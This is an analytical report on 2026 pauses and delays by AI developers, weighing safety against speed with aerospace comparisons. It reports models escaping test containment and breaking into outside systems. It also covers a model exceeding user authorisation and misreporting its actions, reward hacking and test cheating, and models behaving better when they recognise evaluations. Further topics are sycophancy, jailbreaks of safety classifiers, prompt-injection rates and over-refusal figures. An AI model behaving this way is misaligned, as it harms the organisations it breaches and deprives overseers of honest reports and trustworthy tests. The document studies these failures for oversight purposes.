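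By 4 July, before the break-in, the agents had put so much load on an internal server that it failed. OpenAI later recounted that security staff blocked a route the agents could have used to gain more access, removed exposed passwords and rebuilt the server, and that the cyber evaluations then resumed. OpenAI conceded in its technical report that some early signals could have led to an earlier response. Staff had therefore seen a smaller failure first, which is some of the evidence that Barkett and colleagues' argument about normalisation lacked. But they repaired it and didn't come to accept it, so the case only partly matches that of *Challenger*'s O-rings.

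After the break-in, OpenAI stopped running its frontier models in research systems where they could execute code or reach the internet. It also paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release, and held back its largest planned run until 28 August. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) says that meeting the company's new security standards had caused "great cost and delays to frontier research", but gives no figure for the cost.

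OpenAI used to monitor only the work it considered riskiest, but now monitors all reinforcement learning and evaluations that involve tools for its more capable models. It estimates that this takes about 20% as much computing power as running the models it monitors, which is the clearest figure for the resources a safety measure requires. The pause ended after two weeks, but the company has to keep paying for the monitoring.

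OpenAI's disclosure led Anthropic to check its own tests. On 30 July, Anthropic reported that Claude models had got into the systems of three organisations during outside evaluations, because someone had left an internet connection open. On 4 August, the UK AI Security Institute, a government testing body, reported that Claude Mythos 5 had taken unauthorised actions online during one of its tests.

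Anthropic paused outside cyber evaluations of unreleased models and briefly paused its own cyber evaluations. It also paused higher-risk training environments for several weeks. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) lists the terms on which work resumed. Outside testers must now confirm before each evaluation that the test machines are sealed, tell the model what is off limits, and monitor it continuously. Most of the paused training had resumed by 31 August, but some environments still needed a manual review or a better detector.

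Public statements were a poor guide to whether training had been paused. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) reported that Anthropic said in mid-August its most capable models would not need a pause if it followed the safeguards in a 186-page report. Two weeks later, Anthropic disclosed that it had paused some training for several weeks, so the pause was probably already under way when it made the first statement. The statements don't strictly contradict each other, because Anthropic had stopped certain training environments, not all work on a model.

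### The September pause and its terms

OpenAI had another containment failure on 20 September. It had already moved frontier training to an "offline world", a stored copy of parts of the web, but a model exploited an error in the network settings and reached a public chatbot. According to Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns*, the monitoring system raised an alert after 15 minutes, and OpenAI stopped the run about two and a half hours later.

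In August, OpenAI had said that staff who receive a top-priority alert should pause the activity if they can't rule out a false alarm within 30 minutes. The monitoring worked here, but staff were slow to stop the activity. If the 30-minute rule applied, they took about five times as long as it allowed.

OpenAI then paused training, evaluation and tool use for its most capable models. The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* reported that the company resumed on 1 October, after 11 days. During the pause, teams of OpenAI's own agents tried to break out. The company had kept a few network connections for purposes such as logging, and Business Standard's *OpenAI resumes training AI, blocks internet access over security risks* quoted it as saying that the agents found vulnerabilities "in almost every one of these services". OpenAI fixed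 the vulnerabilities and says none of the routes would have let agents easily reach the internet while hiding from its monitors.

OpenAI now trains its frontier models without live internet access. It has also set aside computing power for continuous attacks on its own defences, and uses the results to help decide whether training can proceed. It plans to keep the internet ban until better safeguards justify wider access, but hasn't said what those safeguards would be, according to Engadget's *OpenAI says it's cutting off internet access for frontier model training*.

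OpenAI itself decided that the work could resume. In a separate review earlier in the year, the AI safety organisations METR and Redwood Research had found several weaknesses in its internal systems. OpenAI told them it had patched every weakness that affected its production safeguards, but The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reported in late October that they had not verified the patches. Under SUBSAFE, by contrast, independent reviewers check the evidence before a submarine goes to sea.

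### Delays after internal checks

Other delays began when a company found a problem in its own work. In February, Anthropic's staff noticed that Mythos Preview was writing notes to "the reviewer" on tasks where nobody had mentioned one. It was also adding excessive disclaimers to earn a reward meant to encourage honesty. Both were signs of reward hacking, in which a model earns rewards without doing the task properly. Anthropic went back to a version saved three days earlier and changed the training environments.

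By spring, the company was building new environments faster than it could check them. It froze all changes for about a month in April, rebuilt its review process and found problems in more than 10% of the environments in use. It put those back into use only after they were fixed. Some flawed environments still got through later, partly because human reviewers dismissed correct warnings as false alarms.

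Anthropic also concluded in April that its exposure to attack was growing faster than its defences. It moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy, and product teams stopped developing most new features. Each team had to meet set conditions before returning to its old work. This is unusually good evidence of a company giving up something with commercial value, because a firm under production pressure would be expected to protect new features.

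The next failures occurred in evaluations. Anthropic admits that its security work had overlooked these, especially the ones run by outsiders, and that it had largely relied on a single layer of protection for them. After studying the incidents, Anthropic wrote that its pre-release tests had given no warning of misalignment so severe. A company can't delay a model because of a danger its tests don't detect, so an absence of delays may reflect weak tests as well as a willingness to take risks.

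OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Astra is the clearest case of a model failing its tests. OpenAI planned to release it in October 2026 but announced in September that it had shelved the release. The model sometimes went beyond what users had authorised without asking, and failed to report its actions accurately. Rai (2026), in *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*, quoted Saachi Jain, the company's head of safety systems, as saying that the model "didn't quite meet the bar". The announcement came just before OpenAI's annual developer conference, where it has launched products before.

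Jain described a design trade-off. Engineers had made the model less likely to give up on difficult tasks, but a persistent model is also more likely to push past a limit. OpenAI could have kept the extra persistence and accepted the risk. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), published on 18 November, still gave GPT-6.1 Astra as an example of a model the company was holding back.

### Delays because of what a model could do

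In April, before the summer's incidents, Anthropic said it would not release Mythos Preview publicly because of cybersecurity concerns, Gizmodo reported. Withholding a model from the public costs sales, but the developer can still use the model and supply it to selected partners. Withholding it also does not protect against what the model does during tests, as the later incident with Mythos 5 showed.

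OpenAI delayed GPT-6 Astra under a written rule. On 7 August, the company announced that Astra might have reached the "Critical" level for hacking in its Preparedness Framework. A model at this level can, for example, find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and work out how to exploit them without a person guiding each step. The framework required OpenAI to slow development until it had adequate safeguards, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026). Astra was not involved in the Hugging Face attack.

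The delay was short. In *Path to Astra* (2026), published 25 days later, OpenAI confirmed that Astra had reached the Critical level and judged its new safeguards sufficient for release. At first, only a small group of testers could use the model's advanced hacking abilities. The ordinary version refused 91.5% of disallowed requests in tests designed to get around its limits, compared with 59% for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol.

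OpenAI also built a test to see whether models would attack the surrounding computers instead of solving a task. GPT-5.6 Sol tried to in 56% of runs and Astra in none. But in the UK AI Security Institute's simulations, Astra was more likely than GPT-5.6 Sol to carry out unauthorised attacks, Mint reported. The tests presented different situations, so both results could be right. The results show that a threshold can force a developer to stop but still leave it considerable freedom to decide when it has done enough.

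### Was there outside pressure?

No government is known to have ordered any of these delays. A White House official told Axios that OpenAI had informed the administration "voluntarily" about the delay to Astra. Outside pressure had a clearer effect on disclosure. Google reported in September that its Gemini model had broken into three companies during a test in May, but only after an enquiry from the Wall Street Journal, according to KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model*.

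Meta's delay of its Muse AI launch is hard to classify. ETV Bharat's *Zuckerberg Says Meta Delayed Muse AI Launch Over Safety Concerns* (2026) reported that chief executive Mark Zuckerberg had cited safety and security concerns. On 5 August, Meta disclosed that a Muse model had broken into another company during a test. That incident may have led to the delay, but the timing alone doesn't show that it did.

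Anthropic announced its most recent delay on 30 November, when its chief executive, Dario Amodei, said that pretraining of the next model would start in January instead of November. The company did not cite an incident as the cause. *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* (Rojas, 2026) reported that the company was moving more than 100 technical staff from work on more capable models to projects such as alignment, which means making models behave as people intend. Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* added that Anthropic had paused general release of new frontier models and would wait 14 days before using a newly trained model to help develop later ones.

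The decision followed months of public warnings and a letter, signed by many Anthropic employees, calling for a coordinated slowdown. Amodei had also been calling for one. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), he wrote that the events of "the last few months" had changed his mind about how much caution was necessary. So the delay was partly a response to the summer's events, even though no specific incident prompted it.

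### How many came before any harm?

Excluding Meta's delay, three of the ten remaining cases followed an incident involving the company's own models, and seven did not. Those seven suggest that developers sometimes give up speed before something has gone wrong.

Only four of the seven came before the summer's break-ins became public, and all four were at Anthropic. OpenAI's delay of Astra, its shelving of GPT-6.1 Astra and Anthropic's November delay came later, when both companies knew that containment could fail and outsiders were watching. The longer interruptions to frontier training also came after July. The only training time Anthropic reported losing before then was three days in February.

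The early total would be three if Anthropic's training freeze and its security programme, which both began in April, were counted as one case. Anthropic described its February and April measures in a post about the July incidents, when it had good reason to show that it had been careful.

Lists of pauses have the opposite bias to accident investigations, because companies announce when they stop but seldom when they consider stopping and carry on. Nolan (2026) reports that only two leading developers had disclosed a pause in training by early September. A full count would also have to include decisions by companies that disclosed nothing.

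### Holding firm or repairing the damage?

OpenAI's handling of GPT-6.1 Astra and Anthropic's work in April support the more favourable reading, that developers hold to safety requirements even when this requires real sacrifices. Both companies gave up products or features, and neither was responding to a newly discovered attack by its own models. Anthropic also paused some training that summer, six months after dropping its pledge to pause, so its behaviour had not weakened along with its written rules.

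The changes after July fit the less favourable reading better. OpenAI extended its monitoring only after Hugging Face's systems had been broken into, although it knew its agents were skilled at hacking. By then it had also seen a different model look for ways to act outside its isolated environment when earlier models would have stopped, as it reported in July.

Cost can explain only some of the missing protections. A company trying to save money might well postpone monitoring that takes an extra 20% of computing power. But telling a model which computers are off limits, or checking that a test machine has no internet connection, costs very little, and Anthropic's evaluations did neither reliably. Inattention explains those gaps better than a deliberate trade-off does, as with the Osprey crews who never learned of the gear assessments.

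Reacting strongly to an incident can also be rational. In the earlier example, 20 releases without an accident barely changed an outsider's confidence in the lower of two accident rates, but a single accident would cut that confidence from 50% to about 33%. A developer that spends more on safety after an accident may have learned something, which Barkett and colleagues' test is meant to detect. That doesn't excuse the developer for lacking a protection that was already justified before the accident.

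The incidents were also mild compared with the catastrophes that safety frameworks are meant to prevent. In that sense, OpenAI and Anthropic responded to warnings, whereas NASA kept flying despite finding eroded O-rings. But four developers disclosed break-ins by their models in about two months, so containment failures were no longer rare. The response to them is weak evidence of how a developer treats a danger that has never materialised, and the restrictions on Mythos Preview and Astra are better evidence.

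In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, the blogger thezvi writes that Anthropic sometimes makes sacrifices to do the right thing, sometimes doesn't, and sometimes is forced to act. Amodei claims that the company has often given up revenue or much of its commercial lead for its mission. Neither gives figures for these sacrifices, which an outsider would need to judge how firmly the company holds to its requirements when they hurt its business.

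### Commercial reasons to wait

A delay can be good for business as well as for safety. GPT-6.1 Astra exceeded its instructions and misreported its work, and customers would probably have noticed both within days. Companies that sell software to do people's work have a commercial reason to fix such faults. The decision to shelve the model is therefore weaker evidence than it first appears that developers will accept delays to protect against rare events.

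Liability gave developers another reason to act. Many harms from AI are hard to trace, but a break-in has an identifiable victim, and records can connect it to a particular developer. OpenAI has told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents. Each could in principle make a claim or take its business elsewhere, so OpenAI could expect to bear more of the cost of another escape than of a harm that nobody could trace.

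A company with limited computing capacity can lose little revenue by delaying a new model. Suppose it has enough chips to earn $10 billion a year, and customers already want $12 billion worth of its existing models. A new model that attracts another $3 billion of demand would add little revenue until the company gets more chips, unless it can charge more for each hour of computing. Delaying the model would then cost much less than $3 billion. None of the companies gave limited capacity as a reason, and limited capacity would not explain why OpenAI interrupted training that it was ready to run.

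In August, OpenAI and Anthropic were both preparing to sell shares to the public, and either another break-in or a long delay could have frightened investors. *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (Ortutay, 2026) reports that Anthropic raised $81 billion in its share sale on 19 November. Amodei announced the training delay 11 days later, when the company already had the money but also had new shareholders to answer to. Anthropic's market value had reached $2 trillion on the first day of trading and later settled at around $1.3 trillion, but AI shares were falling generally, so the drop doesn't measure what investors thought of the delay.

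## How do AI systems change the trade-off between safety and speed?

AI developers can shelve a model, repair it and release it later, and they can often withdraw a faulty model after release. Both are much harder for aircraft manufacturers. AI models also differ from aircraft and weapons in how quickly use exposes their faults, how much customers care about safety, what resources safeguards consume, and how reliable test results are. Some of these differences help keep safety requirements in place, but others let a developer drop a requirement without anyone noticing.

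### Changing a model after release

A company that runs a model on its own computers can replace it for every user at once. The US Navy, by comparison, aims to finish fitting safer gears to Osprey aircraft by 2033.

In April 2025, OpenAI reversed an update to GPT-4o, a model used in ChatGPT, within days of releasing it. *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (OpenAI, 2025) says the update made the model sycophantic, or too eager to please. It flattered users and also validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. The rollout began on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. By Sunday OpenAI could see that something was wrong, and that night it changed the model's standing instructions. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

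OpenAI thinks several changes, each of which had looked good on its own, combined to cause the fault. One was a new training reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Together, the changes seem to have weakened the main reward signal, which had kept sycophancy in check.

Before OpenAI launched the update, automated tests of the model's behaviour generally looked good, and the small number of users who had tried it seemed to like it. Some of the company's expert testers, however, said that the model "felt" slightly off. OpenAI launched the update despite these concerns because the test and user results were good. It later called this the wrong decision.

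Steven Adler, a former safety researcher at OpenAI, told Fortune (2025) that the company's published specification for model behaviour already had an entire section against sycophancy. But none of the pre-release tests checked for it. The safety tests that could block a launch dealt mostly with direct harm by malicious users, while OpenAI used results on faults such as deception more to track progress. OpenAI didn't mention a deadline or a budget, so the case is better evidence that measured benefits outweigh unmeasured risks, as in Holmstrom and Milgrom's model, than that schedule pressure outweighs them.

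Quick revision greatly reduces the harm from a fault that hurts people one at a time. OpenAI withdrew a ChatGPT update after three days, when the product had 500 million weekly users, according to the company's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. If the update had seriously harmed one user in a million each week, it would have harmed 500 people a week, or about 210 before it was withdrawn. Had the repair taken a year, the total would have been 26,000. Testing an update beforehand is therefore less valuable when a company can withdraw it, and a company can reasonably test a change of tone less thoroughly than Boeing should test flight-control software.

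This reasoning doesn't apply to harm that happens all at once. If a model helps someone build a weapon, withdrawing the model the next morning doesn't undo that help. A developer that is used to fixing things later may postpone protections against this kind of harm too, although it has a good reason to postpone only protections against harm it can still correct.

A rollback also restores whatever was wrong with the earlier version. The forum post *OpenAI's myopia just keeps causing alignment problems* claims that GPT-4o kept contributing to delusions and suicides after OpenAI withdrew the update. The post's author admits writing it furiously in an afternoon, so it is weak evidence.

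Frequent revision also makes safety evidence go out of date. OpenAI released five major updates to GPT-4o's personality and helpfulness in about a year, and any of them could have introduced a new fault. Test results for an aircraft stay useful longer because its design changes more slowly.

Developers lose this flexibility when they publish a model's weights, because anyone can download and keep them. The commentator Roetzer, quoted by Marketing AI Institute, pointed out that OpenAI couldn't have rolled back GPT-4o if it had been an open model. The developer can publish a corrected version, but nobody has to use it. In this respect, open models are harder to correct than aircraft, which the authorities can ground.

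Open models therefore need more protection before release, but they had less in one set of tests. UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic models bypass evaluation systems less often* reported that the company Gray Swan tested whether instructions hidden in the material a model reads can take control of it. Open models were generally more vulnerable than closed ones. The worst result was 94.3%, for one of Nvidia's open models, and the best was 2.3%, for Google's closed Gemini 4 Argon.

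### What mass use exposes

Common faults show up much sooner in an AI system with many users than in an aircraft. The military recorded 16 clutch failures on the Osprey in about 13 years, whereas OpenAI saw within two days of monitoring that GPT-4o had a problem.

Safeguards against misuse are also tested more often than armour, because people constantly try to get past chatbots' filters, while a military aircraft may never meet an enemy. In February 2025, Anthropic invited the public to break a new set of filters called Constitutional Classifiers. According to Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), the filters held for five of the seven days, and then four participants passed all eight levels of the challenge. The 339 people who passed at least one level spent about 3,700 hours on it in total. In an earlier trial, 183 people spent a little over 3,000 hours across two months attacking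 a prototype, and none of them fully broke it. The prototype was stricter, so the results aren't directly comparable, but the public challenge accumulated hours of testing faster.

Anthropic learned of these failures because it ran the challenge and paid the four successful participants a total of $55,000. But someone who gets real help with a weapon would keep quiet about it.

Mass use can also produce very large numbers of trials. By the rule of three, a billion conversations without a particular failure would show that its rate was below 3 in a billion, provided that somebody would have noticed the failure and that the conversations resembled the situations where it could occur. Ordinary conversations meet both conditions for rude or flattering answers. They provide almost no evidence about the risk of a catastrophe that requires a skilled attacker, or a model working unsupervised for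 days with access to other computers, because they meet neither condition for it.

User feedback can even be misleading. The sycophantic version of GPT-4o did better in ratings and trials because people like being agreed with. By contrast, passengers' opinions have no effect on how an aircraft flies.

Developers can turn some of what they learn from a model's use into tests for the next one. In July 2026, OpenAI reported that it had paused internal use of a new model, designed to work for long periods, because of incidents during that use. OpenAI built tests from those incidents and found that improving the model's results on them also made it behave more safely in real use. Such tests protect against failures that have already happened in some form, so they probably help least with rare failures.

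Mass use makes it hard to neglect a frequent, visible fault for long. But it may make it easier to neglect the risk of a rare catastrophe, because a manager can point to a billion uneventful conversations as evidence of safety.

### Safety that customers notice

Some safety work improves the product, so a company under commercial pressure has a reason to keep doing it. Other safety work is invisible to customers or annoys them. The examples in the table show how much the incentive to do safety work depends on what customers see.

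| Fault | What customers notice | Commercial effect of preventing it |
|---|---|---|
| The model invents results or cheats on a task | Wrong work, sooner or later | Makes the product better |
| The model flatters its users | Pleasant answers | May make users like it less at first |
| A filter refuses harmless requests | Refusals | Makes the product better, but may weaken the filter |
| The model helps someone else build a weapon | Nothing, until there is a disaster | Adds cost and some wrong refusals |
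| The model escapes during a test | Nothing, unless the company or a victim reports it | Adds cost and delay |

R&D World quotes OpenAI's safety report on GPT-5.6, which acknowledged that the model had sometimes cheated on tasks and fabricated research results. Anyone who pays for research help wants that fixed. In Gray Swan's later tests, the seven models that best avoided reward hacking were all from OpenAI and Anthropic. UA.News reports a reward-hacking rate of 0.8% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra across 25 scenarios.

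This fits the idea that companies fix what customers notice, but other results in the same tests don't. Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash cheated in 62.8% of cases and SpaceXAI's Grok 4.7 in 50.9%. Both are commercial products, so commercial incentives don't guarantee that a company will fix cheating. Their customers may care more about price or speed, or may not notice the cheating.

OpenAI needed a rule on sycophancy because customers' liking for it worked against safety. After the GPT-4o case, the company promised to treat behaviour problems, such as deception and unreliability, as grounds for blocking a launch even when user trials go well. Its later decision to shelve GPT-6.1 Astra is consistent with that promise.

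Developers have the least commercial incentive to provide protections that customers never see, such as containment during tests and defences against the theft of model weights. Wang and colleagues found the worst scores on defences against weight theft.

### Computing power instead of weight

The F-35 programme removed fire protection to save weight. The comparable drawbacks of an AI safeguard are that it uses computing power, slows responses and wrongly refuses some requests. For example, a filter that checks the whole answer before showing it makes the user wait, so Anthropic's filters check the answer while the model is still writing it.

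The best figures on these drawbacks come from successive versions of those filters. Anthropic's first prototype refused too many harmless questions and used too much computing power to be practical. The company reduced both problems in the version it described in February 2025, and again in one it described in January 2026. Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* compares the two later versions.

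| Version | Extra computing power | Harmless requests wrongly refused |
|---|---|---|
| February 2025 | 23.7% | 0.38% |
| January 2026 | About 1% | 0.05% |

A company that spends $1 billion a year running its models would pay $237 million for the older filters and about $10 million for the newer ones. Out of a million harmless requests, the older filters would refuse 3,800 and the newer ones 500. The older filters' 0.38% refusal rate is uncertain because it is based on only about 19 refusals in 5,000 conversations, and Anthropic did not find it statistically significant.

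Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, explained where the savings came from. They first made the filter more expensive. A new classifier that read each answer together with the question gave better protection but cost 50% more than the 2025 system. They then put a cheaper classifier in front of it, which reads everything and passes on only about a tenth. If the cheap one costs 1 unit per conversation and the expensive one costs 3, the average falls from 3 units to

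1 + 0.1 × 3 = 1.3

Together with newer models and better engineering, this cut the cost by a factor of 5.4. Finally, they added a very cheap check that reuses calculations the main model has already made, which cut the cost by a further factor of 8. Applied to the original overhead, these steps give

23.7% × 1.5 ÷ 5.4 ÷ 8 ≈ 0.8%

which is close to the 1% that Anthropic reported. The two overheads in the table come from different models, so it is reassuring that the separate steps lead to nearly the same answer.

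On the F-35, a similar improvement would mean cutting the weight of the fuses and valve from 11 pounds to less than half a pound within a year. Engineers can sometimes make parts lighter, but rarely by that much, and they have to fit the new part to every aircraft. An AI developer can deploy a more efficient filter to every user of a hosted model at once.

Cunningham and colleagues wrote that the overhead and refusals of the older version of Anthropic's filter had "limited the deployment viability" of the system. Anthropic responded by funding research to make the filter cheaper to run. Commercial pressure helps safety in such cases only if the company has already decided to keep the protection. If the filter is optional, dropping it saves more money than improving it and requires no research. The figures are Anthropic's own and cover only one kind of safeguard. OpenAI's monitoring of training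 and tests adds about 20% overhead, nearly as much as Anthropic's filters did in 2025.

A low average refusal rate can also hide a high rate for a few users. If biologists send 1,000 of a million harmless requests and the filter refuses half of theirs, those refusals add only 0.05 percentage points to the average. *BioFirewall* (2026) reports a test of how well models screen biological sequences for hazards, which shows how refusals can concentrate in one field. Claude Sonnet 5 refused to deal with 37.6% of the harmless sequences and Claude Opus 4.8 refused 6.6%, though the cause may be the models' training and not a separate filter. A biologist who has a third of their harmless requests refused has a strong reason to demand a weaker safeguard or switch to another company's model.

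The two models also refused most of the toxin sequences, 82.8% for Sonnet 5 and 76.4% for Opus 4.8. Opus 4.8 therefore refused less than a fifth as many harmless sequences as Sonnet 5, but almost as many dangerous ones. Better design can reduce wrong refusals too, but a company that only loosens its filter can report the same reduction.

### Tests that models can recognise or cheat

Unlike a fuel tank that an engineer tests by firing a bullet at it, an AI model may behave differently because it is in a test. Models can look for loopholes, and they can increasingly recognise when they are being tested.

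In June 2026, METR (2026) tried to measure the abilities of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. Its main measure is the time horizon, which is how long a skilled person would need for tasks that the model completes half the time. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn't measure it* says the test has more than 100 coding tasks, which take people from a few minutes to a day. METR counts exploiting a bug in the test or breaking the rules of a task as cheating. For example, GPT-5.6 Sol extracted hidden code that described the expected answer. METR detected more cheating than in any public model it had tested on the same setup, and the time horizon it measured depended on how it counted those attempts.

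| Treatment of cheating attempts | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Counted as failures, METR's usual method | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Left out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Counted as successes | More than 270 hours | Beyond the range the test can measure reliably |

The highest estimate is about 24 times the lowest, and METR didn't consider any of them robust. If a safety framework required stronger safeguards above 50 hours, for example, whether the model needed them would depend entirely on the scoring rule. METR still concluded that the model had not reached OpenAI's Critical level for AI self-improvement. It relied on the general trend and on other test scores that OpenAI had supplied, so the judgement depended more on the developer's own figures when the independent test didn't produce a robust estimate.

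Recognising a test is a separate problem, which researchers call evaluation awareness. According to O'Brien's *Evaluation Awareness*, a model that recognises a test can look less dangerous, either by deliberately doing badly on a test of dangerous abilities or by appearing more cooperative than it really is. OpenAI uses static tests, monitoring and adversarial audits together because each has its own blind spots, according to its *How we measure alignment* (2026). Chow (2026) reported in *Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to 'game' safety tests* that Chinese models had gone from almost no evaluation awareness to nearly the American level within a few months.

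A small experiment with Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 illustrates the danger. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, the blogger peralice (2026) gave the model a task with an incentive to take a forbidden shortcut, and the model took it in 34% of attempts. When peralice added a line saying that the task was part of a benchmark of agents' behaviour, the rate fell to 7%. The same line made little difference for the earlier Fable 5.1, with rates of 57% and 53%. The experiment took a couple of days and used a single, rather artificial task, and peralice calls the findings very tentative.

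If noticing a test has the same effect as being told about it, a developer could badly misjudge such a model. Suppose the model notices 80% of tests but mistakes only 10% of real tasks for tests. The developer would measure a cheating rate of

0.8 × 7% + 0.2 × 34% = 12.4%

while the rate in real use would be

0.1 × 7% + 0.9 × 34% = 31.3%

Awareness of being tested can also make a model look worse than it is. Infobae's *OpenAI admitió que sus modelos de IA detectan cuándo los evalúan* (2026) describes a study in which Joy Hsu and Sam Arnesen tested whether six OpenAI models respect warnings and compared the results with the models' behaviour in similar situations in real programming work. All six did worse in the test, by 10.2 to 37.4 percentage points. The models' written reasoning mentioned an evaluation in 57.0% to 83.7% of cases in the test, compared with 4.6% to 23.5% in real use.

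Hsu and Arnesen attribute this to the models often guessing wrongly what the test was for. Models succeeded 61.3% of the time when they correctly guessed that they should respect the warnings, but only 22.8% of the time when they thought the test was about resisting malicious instructions, presumably because they treated the warnings as a trick. The researchers caution that they could match tests to real cases only approximately and that six models are a small sample.

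Safety is easier to trade away when evaluations can wrongly pass or wrongly fail a model. A model may pass because it recognised the test, so a developer can complete every required evaluation and still lack the protection it was meant to provide, much as the Ministry of Defence had a safety case for the Nimrod although the aircraft was unsafe. If a model fails, managers who want to release it can plausibly blame an unrealistic test. Weapons programme managers used the same argument to dismiss cybersecurity test results, with less evidence for it.

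More realistic tests can help. *Predicting LLM safety before release by simulating deployment* proposes replaying real conversations, with identifying details removed, to see how a new model would respond. This tests the model on what people actually ask and gives it fewer clues that it is being tested. But according to Infobae, OpenAI has warned that a model can still recognise the simulation if the simulated tools give inconsistent replies. Past conversations are also unlikely to include the rare events that matter most.

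Keeping tests realistic takes continual work, because newer models may detect a test that earlier models did not. Research reduced the cost of Anthropic's filters, but a trustworthy test probably becomes more expensive with each new model. A test that catches half as many faults is also worth half as much, even if it still takes a week. A manager who wants to save time therefore has a better argument for cutting tests than for cutting filters.

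METR drew some comfort from GPT-5.6 Sol's obvious misbehaviour, because it suggested that OpenAI could also detect more dangerous tendencies. METR would be more worried if later models misbehaved much less, since they might have learned to avoid detection. By this reasoning, the very low rates of cheating in Gray Swan's later tests are not enough to show whether the models have improved or recognise the tests.

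### Harm before release

Even a perfect test before release would come too late for some harms. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face during an evaluation, before anyone had to decide whether to release them. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the testing organisation Apollo Research, wrote in a post quoted by Axios that a smart misaligned model "will cause harm during training or internal evals already". He concluded that public release was no longer the important barrier.

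Testing some technologies has always been dangerous, as Uber's accident shows, but people can usually see a test car or aircraft and keep away from it. An AI model under test may need only a network connection to reach computers anywhere in the world, and their owners don't know the test is happening.

The timing of a safety requirement therefore matters more for AI. The live-fire law requires testing before full production, which is early enough for a fighter aircraft because a few test aircraft put hardly anyone outside the programme at risk. SUBSAFE requires certification before sea trials, when a submarine first faces the danger. A capable AI model needs containment and monitoring before its first risky training task or test.

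Extra testing can also add risk if containment is weak. Suppose a model has a 1-in-1,000 chance of escaping in each test run. The chance of at least one escape is 39% over 500 runs and 63% over 1,000. A developer that doubles its testing to make a release safer would expose other people to more danger before the release. If the chance per run were one in a million, the risk over 1,000 runs would be only 0.1%, so developers may have to fund containment before they fund more tests.

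## Who sets safety requirements for AI, and who can enforce them?

In a US weapons programme, an armed service writes the requirements, a contractor builds to them, and the Pentagon test office, which doesn't answer to the programme manager, reports on the result. A frontier AI developer usually does nearly all of this itself. It writes its own safety framework, decides which models the framework covers, runs most of the tests, judges the results and chooses the release date.

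The F-35 programme removed a coolant valve despite having separate offices, so dividing the work between offices does not guarantee that safety features are kept. But the division meant that someone with no stake in the delivery date recorded what the programme had removed. At a frontier developer, the people who would gain time from relaxing a requirement can often relax it themselves, and outsiders may learn of the change only if the company announces it or an employee discloses it.

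### Rules that companies write for themselves

AI companies' safety frameworks meet some of the conditions that protected requirements under SUBSAFE and the live-fire law. They specify the dangers they cover, such as hacking, and can delay a release until the company has evidence that its safeguards work, as OpenAI's did with GPT-6 Astra. The companies also publish test results, though sometimes late.

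The frameworks mostly lack a requirement for outside approval. OpenAI itself decided that GPT-4.1 needed no safety report and that Astra's new safeguards were good enough. Anthropic removed its own pledge to pause. Neither company needed an outsider's consent, whereas a submarine's programme manager would.

The case for letting developers write the rules is reasonable. They know their models best, and a regulator's list of compulsory tests could be out of date before it took effect. But SUBSAFE shows that rules can stay current even if a technology's builders don't control them.

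Self-set rules also vary a great deal between companies, and a strict framework at one company doesn't bind the others. The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on AI risk, has outside reviewers grade developers' safety practices. In its *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026), Anthropic got the highest overall grade, while xAI, the Chinese company DeepSeek and the French company Mistral failed. The institute's views may affect what it chooses to grade.

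### What it costs to wait alone

On 28 July 2026, employees of the leading AI companies published a statement, "Pacing the Frontier". More than 1,200 people signed it, including senior executives (Nolan, 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*). They asked the US government to help build the tools for slowing AI development in case that becomes necessary but, as The Decoder pointed out, didn't ask for a pause.

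The letter's best-known claim is about competition. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) summarised it as an acknowledgement that no company can risk slowing down alone. The letter's own wording is milder. The signatories wrote that each company and country is "under intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow that acceleration" (reproduced by the blogger Mowshowitz, 2026, in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace*).

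OpenAI and Anthropic both stopped some work on their own that summer, and in November Anthropic postponed training its next model without waiting for its rivals. So a company can slow down alone for weeks or months. The letter is better evidence that doing so puts the company at a disadvantage, which may grow with the length of the delay.

The signatories know this pressure at first hand, but it also suits them to blame competition because they work for the competitors. They also weren't a representative sample. According to a rough count quoted by Mowshowitz, 4% of staff across three companies signed on the first evening, ranging from 9.8% at Anthropic to 1.9% at Google. Axios reported that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said his company had helped shape the wording.

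Axios compared the companies' position to a prisoner's dilemma, in which each player does better by acting selfishly, whatever the other does, but if both act selfishly, both end up worse off than if both had cooperated. The comparison holds only if AI companies face the same incentives.

Developers A and B each have a new model ready. Each can release it now or spend two more months on safety work. If they release at the same time, now or later, each earns $2 billion from its model. If only one releases now, it takes $1 billion of business from the other. A release without the extra work has a 2% chance of causing an accident that would cost each company $30 billion, because customers would lose confidence in the whole industry. Each early release therefore lowers both companies' expected profit by

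2% × $30 billion = $0.6 billion

The extra work removes this risk. The companies' expected profits, in billions of dollars, are:

| | B waits | B releases now |
|---|---|---|
| A waits | A: 2.0, B: 2.0 | A: 0.4, B: 2.4 |
| A releases now | A: 2.4, B: 0.4 | A: 0.8, B: 0.8 |

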